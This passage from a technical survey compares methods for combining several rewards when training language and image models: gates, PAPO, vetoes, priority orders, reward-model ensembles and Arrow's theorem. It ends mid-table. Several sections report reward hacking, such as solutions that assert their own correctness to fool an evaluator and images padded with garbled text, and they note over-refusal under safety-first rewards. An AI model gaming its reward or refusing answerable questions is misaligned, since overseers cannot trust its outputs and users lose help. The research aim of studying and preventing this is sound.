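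Leng and colleagues trained three models on a mixture of mathematics, code, instruction following and writing, with a gated length reward for every task and a gated reward-model score for writing. Dropping the gated rewards raised the mathematics score by more than seven points on every model, and lowered the writing score by more than four. The gate alone therefore did not keep these rewards from hurting mathematics, though writing still benefited from them.

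CONCUR adjusts each gated reward's normalised scores as little as possible so that an answer with a higher primary score never gets a lower gated score. If the answer with the higher primary score has a length score of 0.3 and the other has 0.9, both get the average, 0.6. In the recommended version, all answers with a perfect primary score also get the same score on each gated reward. In mathematics, where answers are either correct or incorrect, length therefore has no influence among correct answers. Across 15 benchmarks, this version averaged 58.7, 64.0 and 59.1 on the three models, compared with 54.3, 58.4 and 53.9 for GDPO. The length score of correct mathematics answers fell during training, so the gain in accuracy came with some loss of brevity. On one model, dropping the gated rewards gave better results than CONCUR on mathematics and code.

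*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a length penalty that applies only in groups where a large enough share of the answers pass, so the model isn't penalized for long answers on problems it mostly fails. The penalty compares each answer's length with a percentile of the passing answers' lengths.

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, multiply the rewards instead:

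$$r = R \times \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

where $R$ is the task reward, $\ell$ is the answer's length, $\bar\ell$ is the group's average length, and $\alpha$ controls the strength of the penalty. A wrong answer with $R = 0$ gets nothing however short it is, as with a gate. The formula also works for graded rewards, which have no obvious pass mark. It doesn't impose a strict priority, though. An answer with $R = 0.7$ and a length factor of 0.8 gets 0.56, which beats the 0.54 of an answer with $R = 0.9$ and a length factor of 0.6.

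In one set of experiments, standard GRPO scored 87.2% on the MATH-500 benchmark with about 5,800 tokens per answer, while multiplying the rewards scored 88.7% with about 2,400. An earlier method that penalised length only in correct answers scored 76.0% with a penalty coefficient of 0.01 and 60.5% with 0.2. Even the small coefficient probably lowered accuracy because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels the coefficient whenever every answer in the group is correct.

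### Weakening the secondary reward only in a conflict

Yuan and colleagues object to gating for a different reason. In the example of four answers, C and D are both wrong, and a gate treats them alike even though D is shorter. Their method, Primary Advantage Policy Optimization (PAPO), keeps this difference. It normalises each reward separately and adds the two advantages as usual when they have the same sign or when one of them is zero. When the signs conflict, it first compares the sizes of the two advantages,

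$$c = \alpha\,\frac{|A_{\mathrm{aux}}|}{|A_{\mathrm{pri}}|}$$

with a small constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero, and then shrinks the primary advantage accordingly:

$$A = (1 - \tanh c)\,A_{\mathrm{pri}}$$ The function tanh is 0 at zero and approaches 1 as its input grows. The bracket is therefore always positive, and a conflicting auxiliary reward can shrink the primary advantage almost to nothing but can't reverse its sign.

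When $\alpha = 1$, A and B each get $1 - \tanh(0.58) \approx +0.48$, because their primary advantage is +1 and their auxiliary advantage is −0.58. C did badly on both rewards, so its advantages add up to −1.58. D has a primary advantage of −1 and an auxiliary advantage of +1.73, so it gets $-1 + \tanh(1.73) \approx -0.06$. PAPO then normalises these four results, whose mean is −0.17, within the group.

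| | GDPO | Gated reward | PAPO before the last step | PAPO after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (correct, long) | +0.42 | +1 | +0.48 | +0.77 |
| C (wrong, long) | −1.58 | −1 | −1.58 | −1.67 |
| D (wrong, short) | +0.73 | −1 | −0.06 | +0.13 |

D now ranks below both correct answers, but its advantage is positive again, so training still reinforces a wrong answer. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the last step can change signs. They argue that this is not an inversion because the step only moves the common reference point, and they prove that an answer with a positive primary advantage always ends up ranked above one with a negative primary advantage. This guarantee is weaker than a gate's, because the sign determines whether training makes an answer more or less likely.

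PAPO also does not help when every answer is wrong. All the primary advantages are then zero, so they cannot conflict with the auxiliary reward, which counts in full. On problems too hard for the model, PAPO therefore favours short wrong answers, just as GDPO does.

Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 17,000 competition problems, with four answers per problem and a limit of 8,000 tokens. They evaluated it on six mathematics benchmarks, both with the model always choosing its most probable next token and with it sampling at random. The table gives average accuracy, with the share of answers within the limit in brackets.

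| | Most probable token | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.4% (56.7%) | 53.9% (56.6%) |
| Summed-reward GRPO | 51.0% (81.2%) | 52.5% (96.9%) |
| GDPO | 50.9% (77.6%) | 52.3% (97.7%) |
| PAPO | 59.9% (87.6%) | 60.0% (89.9%) |

PAPO greatly improved accuracy in both tests. It also seems to have improved brevity in the first, but under random sampling it kept fewer answers within the length limit than GRPO or GDPO did. This tradeoff follows from PAPO's design, which gives length a lower priority than accuracy.

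In a test of tool use, the primary reward was for correctness and the auxiliary reward was for making fewer tool calls. PAPO scored 89.9%, GRPO 87.7% and GDPO 86.9%. PAPO and GRPO both averaged 0.33 calls per question, and GDPO averaged 0.25. With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, PAPO scored about five points higher than GRPO but made slightly more calls, 0.44 against 0.38.

Yuan and colleagues also adapted the rule to PPO, which estimates an advantage for every token. They gave PPO's second network separate outputs for the two rewards. This change alone raised average mathematics accuracy from 54.5% to 55.7%, and adding the PAPO formula raised it to 61.1%.

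Yuan and colleagues present GDPO as a representative gating method, but by their own description, the length reward in the mathematics runs had no gate. Their results therefore show that PAPO beats adding the two advantages, but not that it beats the simpler gate. They would need that comparison to support their objection to gating.

### A veto in an image generator

A veto is narrower than a gate. It cancels credit from another reward only when a detector finds a particular fault. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) train image generators using a veto, per-reward normalisation and a kind of gate.

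The system has three main rewards. A preference model, trained on about five million human votes, scores an image's general appeal. A *faithfulness* checklist tests whether the image contains what the prompt requested, and a *constraints* checklist tests whether it contains things the user would not want. The system normalises each reward across the whole batch and weights all three equally.

The prompt, rather than another reward, determines whether the constraint reward counts. A language model classifies each prompt by how literally the user wants it followed, and the constraint reward counts only for strict prompts. A request for an impressionist country road, for example, leaves room for an unrequested figure or some flowers, so the reward would be inappropriate. Applying the reward only to strict prompts raised the trained model's win rate against the original FLUX.2-dev from 60.5%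 to 64.2%, as judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Ban and colleagues then examined 205 failures of the resulting model and found two common tricks. It added garbled text that nobody had requested, and it made images look like photographs when the prompt specified another style. They built detectors for both. If $z$ is an image's normalised preference score and $v$ is 1 when a relevant detector finds a fault and 0 when none does, the preference score becomes

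$$\bar z = z - v\max(z, 0)$$

An image with garbled text and a preference score of +2 therefore has its score reduced to 0. A garbled image with a score of −1 stays at −1, and a clean image keeps its score. Avoiding the fault adds no bonus, so the model can't raise its reward merely by passing the detectors' checks.

How the detectors' verdicts are combined with the other rewards seems to matter. When Ban and colleagues added the verdicts as an ordinary fourth reward, the win rate was 52.6%, compared with 63.5% when they used them as a veto. The model trained without any detectors reached 64.2%, so the veto was clearly the better way to use them but not an improvement overall. The best result, 66.0%, came from averaging the parameters of the models trained with and without the veto. On a public leaderboard where people compare images blind, that combined model scored 1,202, and the original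 FLUX.2-dev scored 1,133. Each setting was trained only once.

### The first reward as dictator

Under a strict priority order, the second reward matters only when the first scores two responses equally, just as the second letter of a word matters in a dictionary only when the first letters are the same. In social choice theory, the first reward is a dictator because it decides every comparison in which it doesn't tie. Arrow's theorem shows that a rule for ranking three or more options must have a dictator if it meets the theorem's other conditions. Here, how often the first reward ties matters more than whether the rule is fair to the other voters. Unfairness is the usual objection to dictators, but it has little force when the other voter is a reward for brevity.

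If the first reward is a yes-or-no check of correctness, all correct answers tie, and brevity can still determine how they rank. A graded reward seldom gives exact ties, so code that passes 81 of 100 tests would outrank code that passes 80, even if it were ten times as long. Leng and colleagues acknowledge that their method is wrong for a designer who would let a secondary reward outweigh such a small difference.

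Safety raises the same difficulty. In the earlier example of a delicate question, a refusal scored 10 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, and a careful answer scored 4 on both. A strict order with safety first always picks the refusal. Yuan and colleagues also tested PAPO with safety as the primary reward, and note that a model can become safer but less useful by refusing too much. A threshold gives the primary reward less influence than a strict order does. If answers need only 5 out of 10 on the primary reward to receive a secondary mark, and the two marks are then added, an answer with 6 on the primary and 10 on the secondary beats one with 9 and 5.

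Other researchers apply a priority order when they combine models. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) starts from several specialist models, each trained for one objective, and trains a single student to imitate them. For each of the student's answers, the method finds the highest-priority objective that the answer fails and uses the specialist for that objective as the teacher. It also removes any part of the correction that opposes a higher-priority specialist. With four specialists, the student kept about 90% of their gain in accuracy, compared with about 57% for the next best method.

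### What failed answers can teach

Yuan and colleagues' objection that gating discards information is strongest when every answer in a group fails, because all the gated rewards are then zero and the model learns nothing from the group. How much useful information is lost depends on what the secondary reward measures. The length of a wrong answer gives little information about how to find the right one, but other signals can show partial progress.

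In Liu and colleagues' programming experiments, failed answers provided useful information. Programs earned the length reward only if they passed every test. The researchers then added a reward for running without errors, which programs could earn even if they failed tests. With this addition, under GDPO, the share of programs with errors on the CodeContests benchmark fell from 13.2% to 2.5%, while the test pass rate barely changed, from 65.8% to 65.6%. On another benchmark, Taco, errors fell from 36.2% to 28.0%, but the pass rate also fell, from 48.4% to 45.1%.

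*SCOPE-RL* (2026) uses two stages. The first gives partial credit for intermediate steps, so answers with the same final outcome can receive different rewards. The second rewards concise and well-organised reasoning, but only in answers that a program has verified as correct.

*EvoIdeator* (2026), which trains models to propose scientific ideas, switches between two formulas. An idea that meets at least four of the five primary criteria gets a point for each primary criterion it meets. Any other idea gets a point for every criterion it meets, primary or secondary, so that the model has more to learn from early in training. This can undo the priority given to the primary criteria, because an idea that meets three of them and four secondary criteria gets 7 points, while one that meets all five primary criteria gets only 5.

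### When the primary reward is wrong

A more serious objection is that a priority order makes every other reward depend on the first one being right. Suppose a program rejects a correct answer because of its unusual notation. In a sum, good marks for clarity and brevity would make up for part of the error. If the first reward gates the others, the answer loses those marks too and scores the same as nonsense. If the program accepts a wrong answer, that answer gets the secondary marks on top of a reward it should not have received.

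This risk is small for a well-tested checker and larger when a judge supplies the primary reward. In the writing task in *CONCUR*, a judge set the primary reward by scoring against a rubric, and the method forces the other rewards to follow that judge's ranking. Leng and colleagues warn that the judge and the reward model may share preferences and so fail to correct each other. The gains over GDPO were smaller when a second judge from another model family scored the writing.

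Ban and colleagues' veto is a partial remedy because it lets a narrow detector overrule a broad learned reward. They needed the veto because training on preference scores alone kept raising those scores after the images had begun to get worse. But they could build the detectors only after finding the faults in a trained model, so the veto doesn't protect against faults nobody has noticed yet.

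## The case for caution when averaging reward models

Ban and colleagues could only veto faults they had already found. Without needing a list of faults, a developer can train several reward models, called an *ensemble*, to estimate the same quality and be wary of answers on which they disagree. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), the variance of an ensemble's scores is the most common measure of how uncertain a reward is.

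In the earlier examples, two rewards could disagree and both be right, whether they were a correctness check and a brevity score or the ratings of two people with different incomes. But if three reward models estimate how helpful an answer is to the same people, and one gives it 9 while the others give it 2 and 1, at least two of them are wrong.

### Why averaging helps, and how training works against it

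Suppose each model's score is the answer's true quality plus an error that averages zero and has standard deviation $\sigma$. The errors partly cancel in the mean of $J$ models. If the average correlation between two models' errors is $\rho$, the variance of the mean's error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

as Afrin and Shihab (2026) set out in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. With five models and $\sigma = 1$, the variance is 0.2 if the errors are independent and 0.6 if $\rho = 0.5$. In the second case, no number of extra models can bring it below 0.5.

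Reward model errors that average zero over all answers tend to be positive among the highest-scoring answers. Suppose 16 answers are equally good and the errors follow a normal distribution. With one model, the top score overstates its answer's quality by 1.77 points on average. Averaging five independent models reduces this to 0.79, but averaging five correlated ones reduces it only to 1.37. This effect is called the *optimizer's curse*, which *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applies to systems that repeatedly keep their best-scoring change. GRPO likewise reinforces a disproportionate share of overrated answers, so over thousands of updates the language model learns to produce what the reward models overrate.

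The penalty for leaving the reference policy, weighted by $\beta$, limits how much an overestimated reward can raise an answer's odds. Under logarithmic pooling, overestimating an answer's reward by 0.5 multiplies its odds by $e^{0.5/\beta}$, which is 1.65 when $\beta = 1$ and 148 when $\beta = 0.1$. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) derive the resulting loss of true reward and use this exponential factor to explain why a weak penalty leads to reward hacking.

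Errors are also unlikely to be the same size for all answers. *Whether or Where?* (2026) considers a system that draws $N$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score, when the errors are normally distributed but their spread depends on the answer's quality. As $N$ grows, the quality of the chosen answer approaches the level at which the errors have the largest spread. If the spread is largest for poor answers, choosing the highest-scoring of very many answers is worse than choosing one at random.

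### The mean, the minimum and the penalised mean

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining the scores $R_1, \dots, R_K$ that an ensemble gives an answer:

$$\text{mean: } \mu = \frac{1}{K}\sum_i R_i \qquad\quad \text{minimum: } \min_i R_i \qquad\quad \text{penalised mean: } \mu - \lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_i (R_i-\mu)^2$$

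The penalised mean subtracts the variance of the scores from their mean, and $\lambda$ sets how much disagreement lowers the result. A single model can raise the mean by overrating an answer, but the minimum is not an overestimate as long as at least one model does not overrate the answer.

Suppose three models score answer A (3, 3, 3) and answer B (9, 2, 1). B's scores have a variance of 12.67.

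| | A | B | Training reinforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 | 4 | B |
| Minimum | 3 | 1 | A |
| Penalised mean, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 3 | −2.33 | A |

If A and B are the whole group, changing the rule reverses both advantages. Any $\lambda$ above about 0.08 is enough to reverse them. Whether caution is right depends on why the first model gave B a 9. If confident phrasing inflated that score, the mean reinforces a bad answer. If B is an unusual but valid proof that only the first model scored correctly, the minimum suppresses the better answer. The minimum also ignores how many models gave low scores, so it would give (9, 9, 1) the same score as (9, 2, 1).

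### One formula for the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one expression. They imagine an adversary who can move weight from the high-scoring models to the low-scoring ones, but who pays $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new weights and equal weights. The lowest total the adversary can reach is

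$$\tilde r = -\beta \,\ln \frac{e^{-R_1/\beta} + e^{-R_2/\beta} + \dots + e^{-R_K/\beta}}{K}$$

For answer B with $\beta = 1$, the adversary's best weights are about 0.02% on the score of 9, 27% on the 2 and 73% on the 1. The weighted average is then 1.27 and the penalty is 0.51, for a total of 1.79. Answer A gets 3 whatever the weights are.

When $\beta$ is very large, moving any weight costs too much and the formula gives the mean. When $\beta$ approaches zero, moving weight is free, all of it goes to the lowest score, and the formula gives the minimum. Between these limits it expands into a series,

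$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2} - \dots$$

where $\sigma^2$ is now the variance of the ensemble's scores and $\kappa_3$ measures their asymmetry. The first two terms are the penalised mean with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$. Stopping there is exact if the possible rewards follow a normal distribution, and otherwise it is an approximation. For answer B it can be a poor one.

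| $\beta$ | Exact formula | First two terms |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.94 | 3.94 |
| 10 | 3.42 | 3.37 |
| 5 | 2.98 | 2.73 |
| 1 | 1.79 | −2.33 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | −59.33 |

Under the exact formula, B falls below A's score of 3 when $\beta$ drops below about 5.2. At $\beta = 1$ the approximation is lower than any model's score, which is impossible for a weighted average of those scores. The approximation also gives (9, 2, 1) and its mirror image (−1, 6, 7) the same value, because they have the same mean and variance. At $\beta = 5$ the exact formula gives the second set a lower score, 2.64, because it penalises one very low score more than one very high score.

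Hahami and colleagues still recommend the two-term version for small ensembles, because a few scores give little information about a distribution's shape beyond its variance. They calculate that even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71% with five models, so the penalty is imprecise even when a formula sets $\lambda$.

They also set the adversary's $\beta$ equal to the strength of the penalty for leaving the reference policy. This simplification is convenient because it makes the rule most cautious when a weak penalty would amplify errors most. But the formula doesn't establish that caution is correct. A Bayesian derivation in the same paper reverses the signs, so that uncertainty raises an answer's reward, and B gets 5.36 at $\beta = 5$. The optimizer's curse is the reason to prefer the cautious version.

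### The first ensemble experiments

Coste and colleagues needed a known true reward, so they used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judgment. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained five small reward models on the labels, each with a different random seed. In one version, they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters. For each prompt, they drew up to 12,500 answers and kept the one that each rule scored highest.

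With the reversed labels, the ensembles improved the final true reward by up to about 75% over a single model. The mean still led to overoptimisation, where the true reward eventually fell as the selection became stricter, but the minimum and the penalised mean did not. When the researchers trained a model with PPO instead, the minimum and the penalised mean reduced overoptimisation, but preventing it also required a small penalty for moving away from the starting model, with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably.

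Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preferences in *Helping or Herding?* and were less optimistic. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds and turned each into five reward models. The reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two with different pretraining chose different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time. Varying the pretraining was therefore a useful source of diversity. On a summarisation task, the summary chosen by a single reward model beat the original model's 85.3% of the time on average. Averaging the rewards from five models with the same pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and using five with different pretraining raised it to 90%.

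The choice of rule mattered less. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it. Eisenstein and colleagues found the minimum worse overall, although cautious rules did slightly better with smaller models on summarisation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) preferred the minimum for an ensemble whose members share most of one network.

None of the rules can correct an error that all the reward models make. Language models trained with an ensemble learned habits that every member of it rewarded. After training for helpfulness, about half of the answers were lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length in one task, and training for factual accuracy in another produced short summaries with few numbers.

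A more recent comparison, *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026), also found little difference between the rules when combining four reward models trained with different seeds. On pairs of answers that people had judged for helpfulness, the mean agreed with their judgements 55.0% of the time, the minimum 54.8% and the penalised mean 54.6%, compared with 44.6% for a single model. Guessing would give 50%, so the ensembles predicted these judgements poorly under all three rules. The paper's own method, which trains several specialised parts and merges them into one model, generally gave better results than the ensembles when used to train a language model.

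### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging reward models works under certain conditions. As the number of models $n$ grows, the policy that is optimal for their mean under a fixed penalty earns a true reward that approaches the best achievable under the same penalty. The bound on the gap shrinks at a rate of $n^{-1/2}$, so using four times as many models halves the bound.

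The theorem assumes that the models are independent draws from a distribution, such as repeated runs of one training procedure, and that the average score over this distribution equals the true reward for every answer. The second condition matters more, because if the procedure tends to overrate lists, averaging more runs only gives a more precise estimate of the overrated score. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and leave systematic bias to future work.

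Afrin and Shihab's covariance analysis separates the two kinds of error. Let model $j$'s error be $c + u_j$, where $c$ is common to all the models, $u_j$ is its own, and all these parts are independent. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean error}) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J} \qquad\quad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

with disagreement measured as the variance of the models' scores. The common error $c$ appears only in the first expression. An ensemble can therefore agree closely and be badly wrong, or disagree widely and have an accurate mean.

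When reward models share an error, no statistic computed from their scores alone can reveal it. Suppose three models each give a padded answer a score of 8. Its true quality may be 8, with no error, or 5, with a shared error of 3, and the scores are the same in both cases. The penalised mean subtracts nothing in either case because the models agree. To detect the error, a developer needs outside evidence, such as a program that checks the answer or a person who reads it.

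When a system picks the answer with the highest mean score among $K$ answers, errors that vary between answers inflate the chosen score by at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$ in expectation, provided large errors are as rare as in a normal distribution. Here $v$ bounds the spread of the mean's error, including the part the reward models share. Going from 16 answers to 256 doubles $\log K$ and raises the bound by about 41%. An error that affects all answers to a prompt equally doesn't change which one is chosen, because it cancels in the comparison.

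Afrin and Shihab tested several rules on 120 grade-school mathematics problems, using five reward models to choose among a small language model's 32 answers to each. The mean picked a correct answer for 12 problems, the minimum and the penalised mean for 13 each, and the best single model for 9. No rule was reliably better than the mean. But the test could have detected only a large difference, because the language model solved about 3% of problems per attempt and only 44 of the 120 problems had a correct answer among the 32.

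Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, show how a shared error can undermine a long training run. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, without giving it the correct answers. They asked an evaluator model "Is the answer correct?" about each solution, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". When the model evaluated its own solutions, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the result of training on the true answers. But when training continued, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, with assertions that they were correct or many repetitions of the final answer.

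The researchers then averaged the log-probabilities of four evaluators: the model itself and fixed versions of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed again as the average rose. The model had learned patterns of reasoning to which most of the evaluators gave high scores.

Averaging the log-probabilities was already somewhat cautious. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the mean log-probability corresponds to a probability of only 0.29, while the ordinary mean is 0.68. Rentschler and Roberts did not try the minimum, which might have helped if one evaluator had kept rejecting the bad solutions. Outside evidence did work. Accuracy stayed stable when they showed the evaluator the true answer for 10% of the prompts, and it declined only slightly with 1%.

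An error that the reward models share can also make scores too low. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes models that learned to refuse questions they could answer correctly, because the judge gave low scores to answers of that kind. It finds that using a jury of judges did not fix the problem. Taking the minimum score instead of the mean doesn't help here, since the minimum is never higher than the mean.

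### Models with different scales or training data

The minimum depends more than the mean on the models scoring on the same scale. If one model scores from 0 to 1 and two others from 2 to 10, the minimum is always the first model's score, and the other two have no effect. The penalised mean can rank a worse answer above a better one when scales differ, because the penalty counts the difference in units as disagreement. Suppose one model scores out of 10 and another out of 1, and they agree that one answer deserves 80% and another 20%. The scores are (8, 0.8) and (2, 0.2). With $\lambda = 0.5$, the better answer gets −2.08 and the worse one 0.70.

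A sum needs only unit comparability, while the minimum also needs the reward models' constants to match. The Bradley-Terry model depends only on differences between answers to the same prompt, so a reward model that scores every answer to a prompt 10 points lower fits the training data equally well. If the first model in the earlier example did so, the scores would be (−7, 3, 3) for A and (−1, 2, 1) for B. B's mean would still be one point higher than A's, but the minimum would now be −7 for A and −1 for B, so it would favour B instead of A.

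Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this by adding a training term that pushes the reward model's two scores in each pair to sum to zero. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) also centres each model's rewards before taking the minimum. *DARC* (2026) gives each model's scores the same spread as well as the same mean for each prompt.

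Giving every model's scores the same spread can remove the information that a cautious rule needs. In a group containing only A and B, normalising each model's scores gives (−1, +1, +1) for A and (+1, −1, −1) for B. The minimum is now −1 for both, and the mean favours A. This happens because normalising keeps only the fact that 9 was higher than 3, not by how much. Afrin and Shihab instead calibrate the models on separate data before comparing them. In *VoirDire* (2026), calibration made every method of combining judges more accurate on one set of reviews, but it made the plain average less accurate on another.

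Training the models in an ensemble on different data can help by making their errors less alike, but it can also change what their disagreement means. If one model learned from doctors' preferences and another from patients', a gap between their scores may reflect a real difference in what the two groups want. Taking the minimum would then score each answer by the preferences of whichever group liked it less. A model trained mainly on medical questions may also score poems erratically, and one low score is enough to set the minimum.

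### Models with different purposes

When the rewards measure different qualities, an answer must score well on all of them to get a high minimum, as in the earlier example of the careful answer. If correctness and brevity are each rewarded with 0 or 1, a correct but long answer gets a minimum of 0, the same as a wrong one, so a model that hasn't yet produced a correct short answer learns nothing.

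Giving partial credit can also draw a model away from its main reward. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo et al., 2026) analyses a model that can pursue either a difficult main reward or an easier secondary one. It proves that, in an idealised version of GRPO, any rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives credit for success on just one leads the model to pursue the easier reward, wherever it starts. The theorem does not cover taking the minimum of the two rewards, which gives no credit for success on just one. In an experiment with Qwen3-4B, adding the rewards for correctness and brevity produced a model that solved 22.0% of problems within four attempts, compared with 58.1% when brevity counted only for correct answers.

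Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, proposed an earlier compromise that keeps the sum but transforms each reward first:

$$u = \sum_i \log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i - r_i^{\mathrm{ref}})}}$$

Here $r_i^{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reward of a reference answer that is good enough on quality $i$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the fraction is the probability that a rater prefers the new answer to the reference. If raters judge each quality independently once they have seen the answer, the sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good in every respect.

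Suppose one answer has a 0.9 chance of beating the reference on each of helpfulness and harmlessness, while another has a 0.45 chance on helpfulness and a 0.99 chance on harmlessness. The raw Bradley-Terry rewards, measured from the reference, add up to 4.39 for both answers. The products of the probabilities are 0.81 and 0.45, so the transformed sum favours the balanced answer by a factor of about 1.8. The transformation also limits the gain from raising a reward that is already high. With $\beta = 1$, raising one probability from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies an answer's odds by 10 with the raw reward but by only 1.01 with the transformed one.

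Wang and colleagues trained a model to be helpful and harmless, and counted an answer as a success if it scored above the original model's median on both qualities. The transformed sum did better than the best weighted sum of raw rewards, and its lead was largest when training moved the model far from its starting point. Someone still has to choose the reference values, however. A lower reference for one quality makes its reward level off sooner and shifts training towards the others, as lowering its weight would.

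The independence assumption also makes the method unsuitable for combining several estimates of the same quality. If five near-copies of a helpfulness model each give an answer a 0.9 chance of being good, the product is 0.59, although the last four copies add almost no information.

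## Whether the other sampled answers should matter

Suppose two rewards score three answers to one prompt. Answer A gets 1 on the first reward and 0 on the second, and answer B gets 0 and 0.8. The third answer is either C, which gets 5 and 0, or D, which gets 0 and 5. Normalising each reward separately, using a standard deviation that divides by $G$, and then adding the results with equal weights gives these totals:

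| Group | A | B | Third answer | Order of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | −1.17 | +0.49 | +0.68 | B leads by 1.66 |
| A, B and D | +0.53 | −1.22 | +0.69 | A leads by 1.76 |

A and B have the same text and the same scores in both rows, but training reinforces B and suppresses A in the first group and does the reverse in the second. If $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards in the group, A's lead over B is

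$$\frac{1}{\sigma_1} - \frac{0.8}{\sigma_2}$$

Adding C raises the standard deviation of the first reward ($\sigma_1 = 2.16$, $\sigma_2 = 0.38$), so A's 1-point lead on that reward counts for less after normalization. Adding D does the same to B's 0.8-point lead on the second reward ($\sigma_1 = 0.47$, $\sigma_2 = 2.19$). If A and B were the only answers, both would score zero.

Summing the raw scores gives A a total of 1 and B a total of 0.8 whichever other answer is sampled with them, so A stays ahead. The sum satisfies IIA, unlike per-reward normalisation. A better formula for normalising cannot fix that failure, because of a result that goes back to the economist Kenneth Arrow.

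### Arrow's theorem and Sen's extension

Arrow's 1951 theorem concerns rules that combine several voters' rankings of the same candidates into one overall ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five conditions.

- *Universal domain*: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of rankings.
- *Ordering*: the result is a complete ranking with no cycles.
- *Weak Pareto principle*: if every voter ranks $x$ above $y$, so does the result.
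- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the overall order of $x$ and $y$ depends only on how each voter orders $x$ and $y$.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no voter whose strict preferences always prevail.

With three or more candidates, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting on each pair meets every condition except ordering, because its results can form cycles. The Borda count violates IIA, even when the list of candidates is fixed. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, fifteen voters rank four candidates and $z$ beats $x$ by 52 points to 51. One voter then changes a ballot from $y, x, z, w$ to $x, y, w, z$. That voter still ranks $x$ above $z$, and no other ballot changes, but $x$ now beats $z$ by 52 to 51.

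Rewards contain distances as well as rankings, but Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that the impossibility still holds in full if scores are cardinal but not comparable across sources. Under this assumption, rescaling each source's scores separately must not change the rule's result. In Sen's version, IIA says that if two sets of scores agree on A and on B, they must produce the same order of A and B.

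Blackorby and Bossert (2004) show why with a short proof in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*. Suppose a judge gives A 8 and B 7. Multiplying this judge's scores by 99 and subtracting 692 turns them into 100 and 1. A rule that ignores rescaling must treat the two cases alike, so it can use only the fact that the judge prefers A, not the size of the gap. The same method works for any two scores, since a straight line can pass through any two points. A third answer would show whether one point is a large gap by this judge's standards, but under IIA the rule can't use it that way.

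Blackorby and Bossert also consider requiring continuity, which stops small changes in scores from causing large changes in the result. With this requirement added, the only rules left follow one source and ignore all the others, even when that source's scores are tied. A strict priority order with correctness first and brevity as a tie-breaker fails the requirement, because any gain in correctness, however small, outweighs any difference in brevity.

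Per-reward normalisation meets the other conditions. Rescaling the rewards separately doesn't change its result, as Ichihara and colleagues prove. The totals always form a complete ranking, provided a reward on which all answers tie counts as zero. If every source scores A above B, then A's normalised scores are all higher and so is its total. No source is a dictator, because in a group of three or more answers, a source's normalised gap between two of them can be small enough for another source to outweigh it. By Sen's result, the method must therefore violate IIA, as must any other scale-free formula that respects unanimity and has no dictator. For example, dividing each reward by its range instead of its standard deviation ranks B above A in the group with C (1 to 0.2), but A above B in the group with D (1 to 0.16).

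The other positions avoid the theorem's conclusion by assuming that scores carry more information, or by accepting a dictator. A raw sum assumes that the rewards' units are comparable. The minimum of several reward models assumes that their levels are comparable, so that a 3 from one means the same as a 3 from another. A strict priority order makes the first reward a dictator. A gate assumes that its pass mark means something on its own. The encyclopedia describes a similar approach from welfare economics, the *head-count rule*, which ranks policies by how few people they leave below a welfare level of zero and breaks ties with one fixed person's ranking. The only comparison between people it needs is a shared meaning of zero.

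A developer could also give up universal domain. *Beyond Arrow* (2026), which applies the theorem to benchmarks that rank AI models on several metrics, looks for restrictions on the metrics' rankings that make a consistent result possible. A standard restriction is *single-peakedness*, which holds, for example, when every judge has a favourite length and likes an answer less the further it is from that length. Majority votes then cannot run in cycles. Judges who score several qualities at once are unlikely to share a single scale like this, and training keeps changing the answers they must rank.

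### Changes of order and changes of sign

Even with the raw sum, the other answers have some influence because GRPO subtracts the group mean. These are the advantages of A and B under summed-reward GRPO in three groups.

| Group | A (total 1) | B (total 0.8) |
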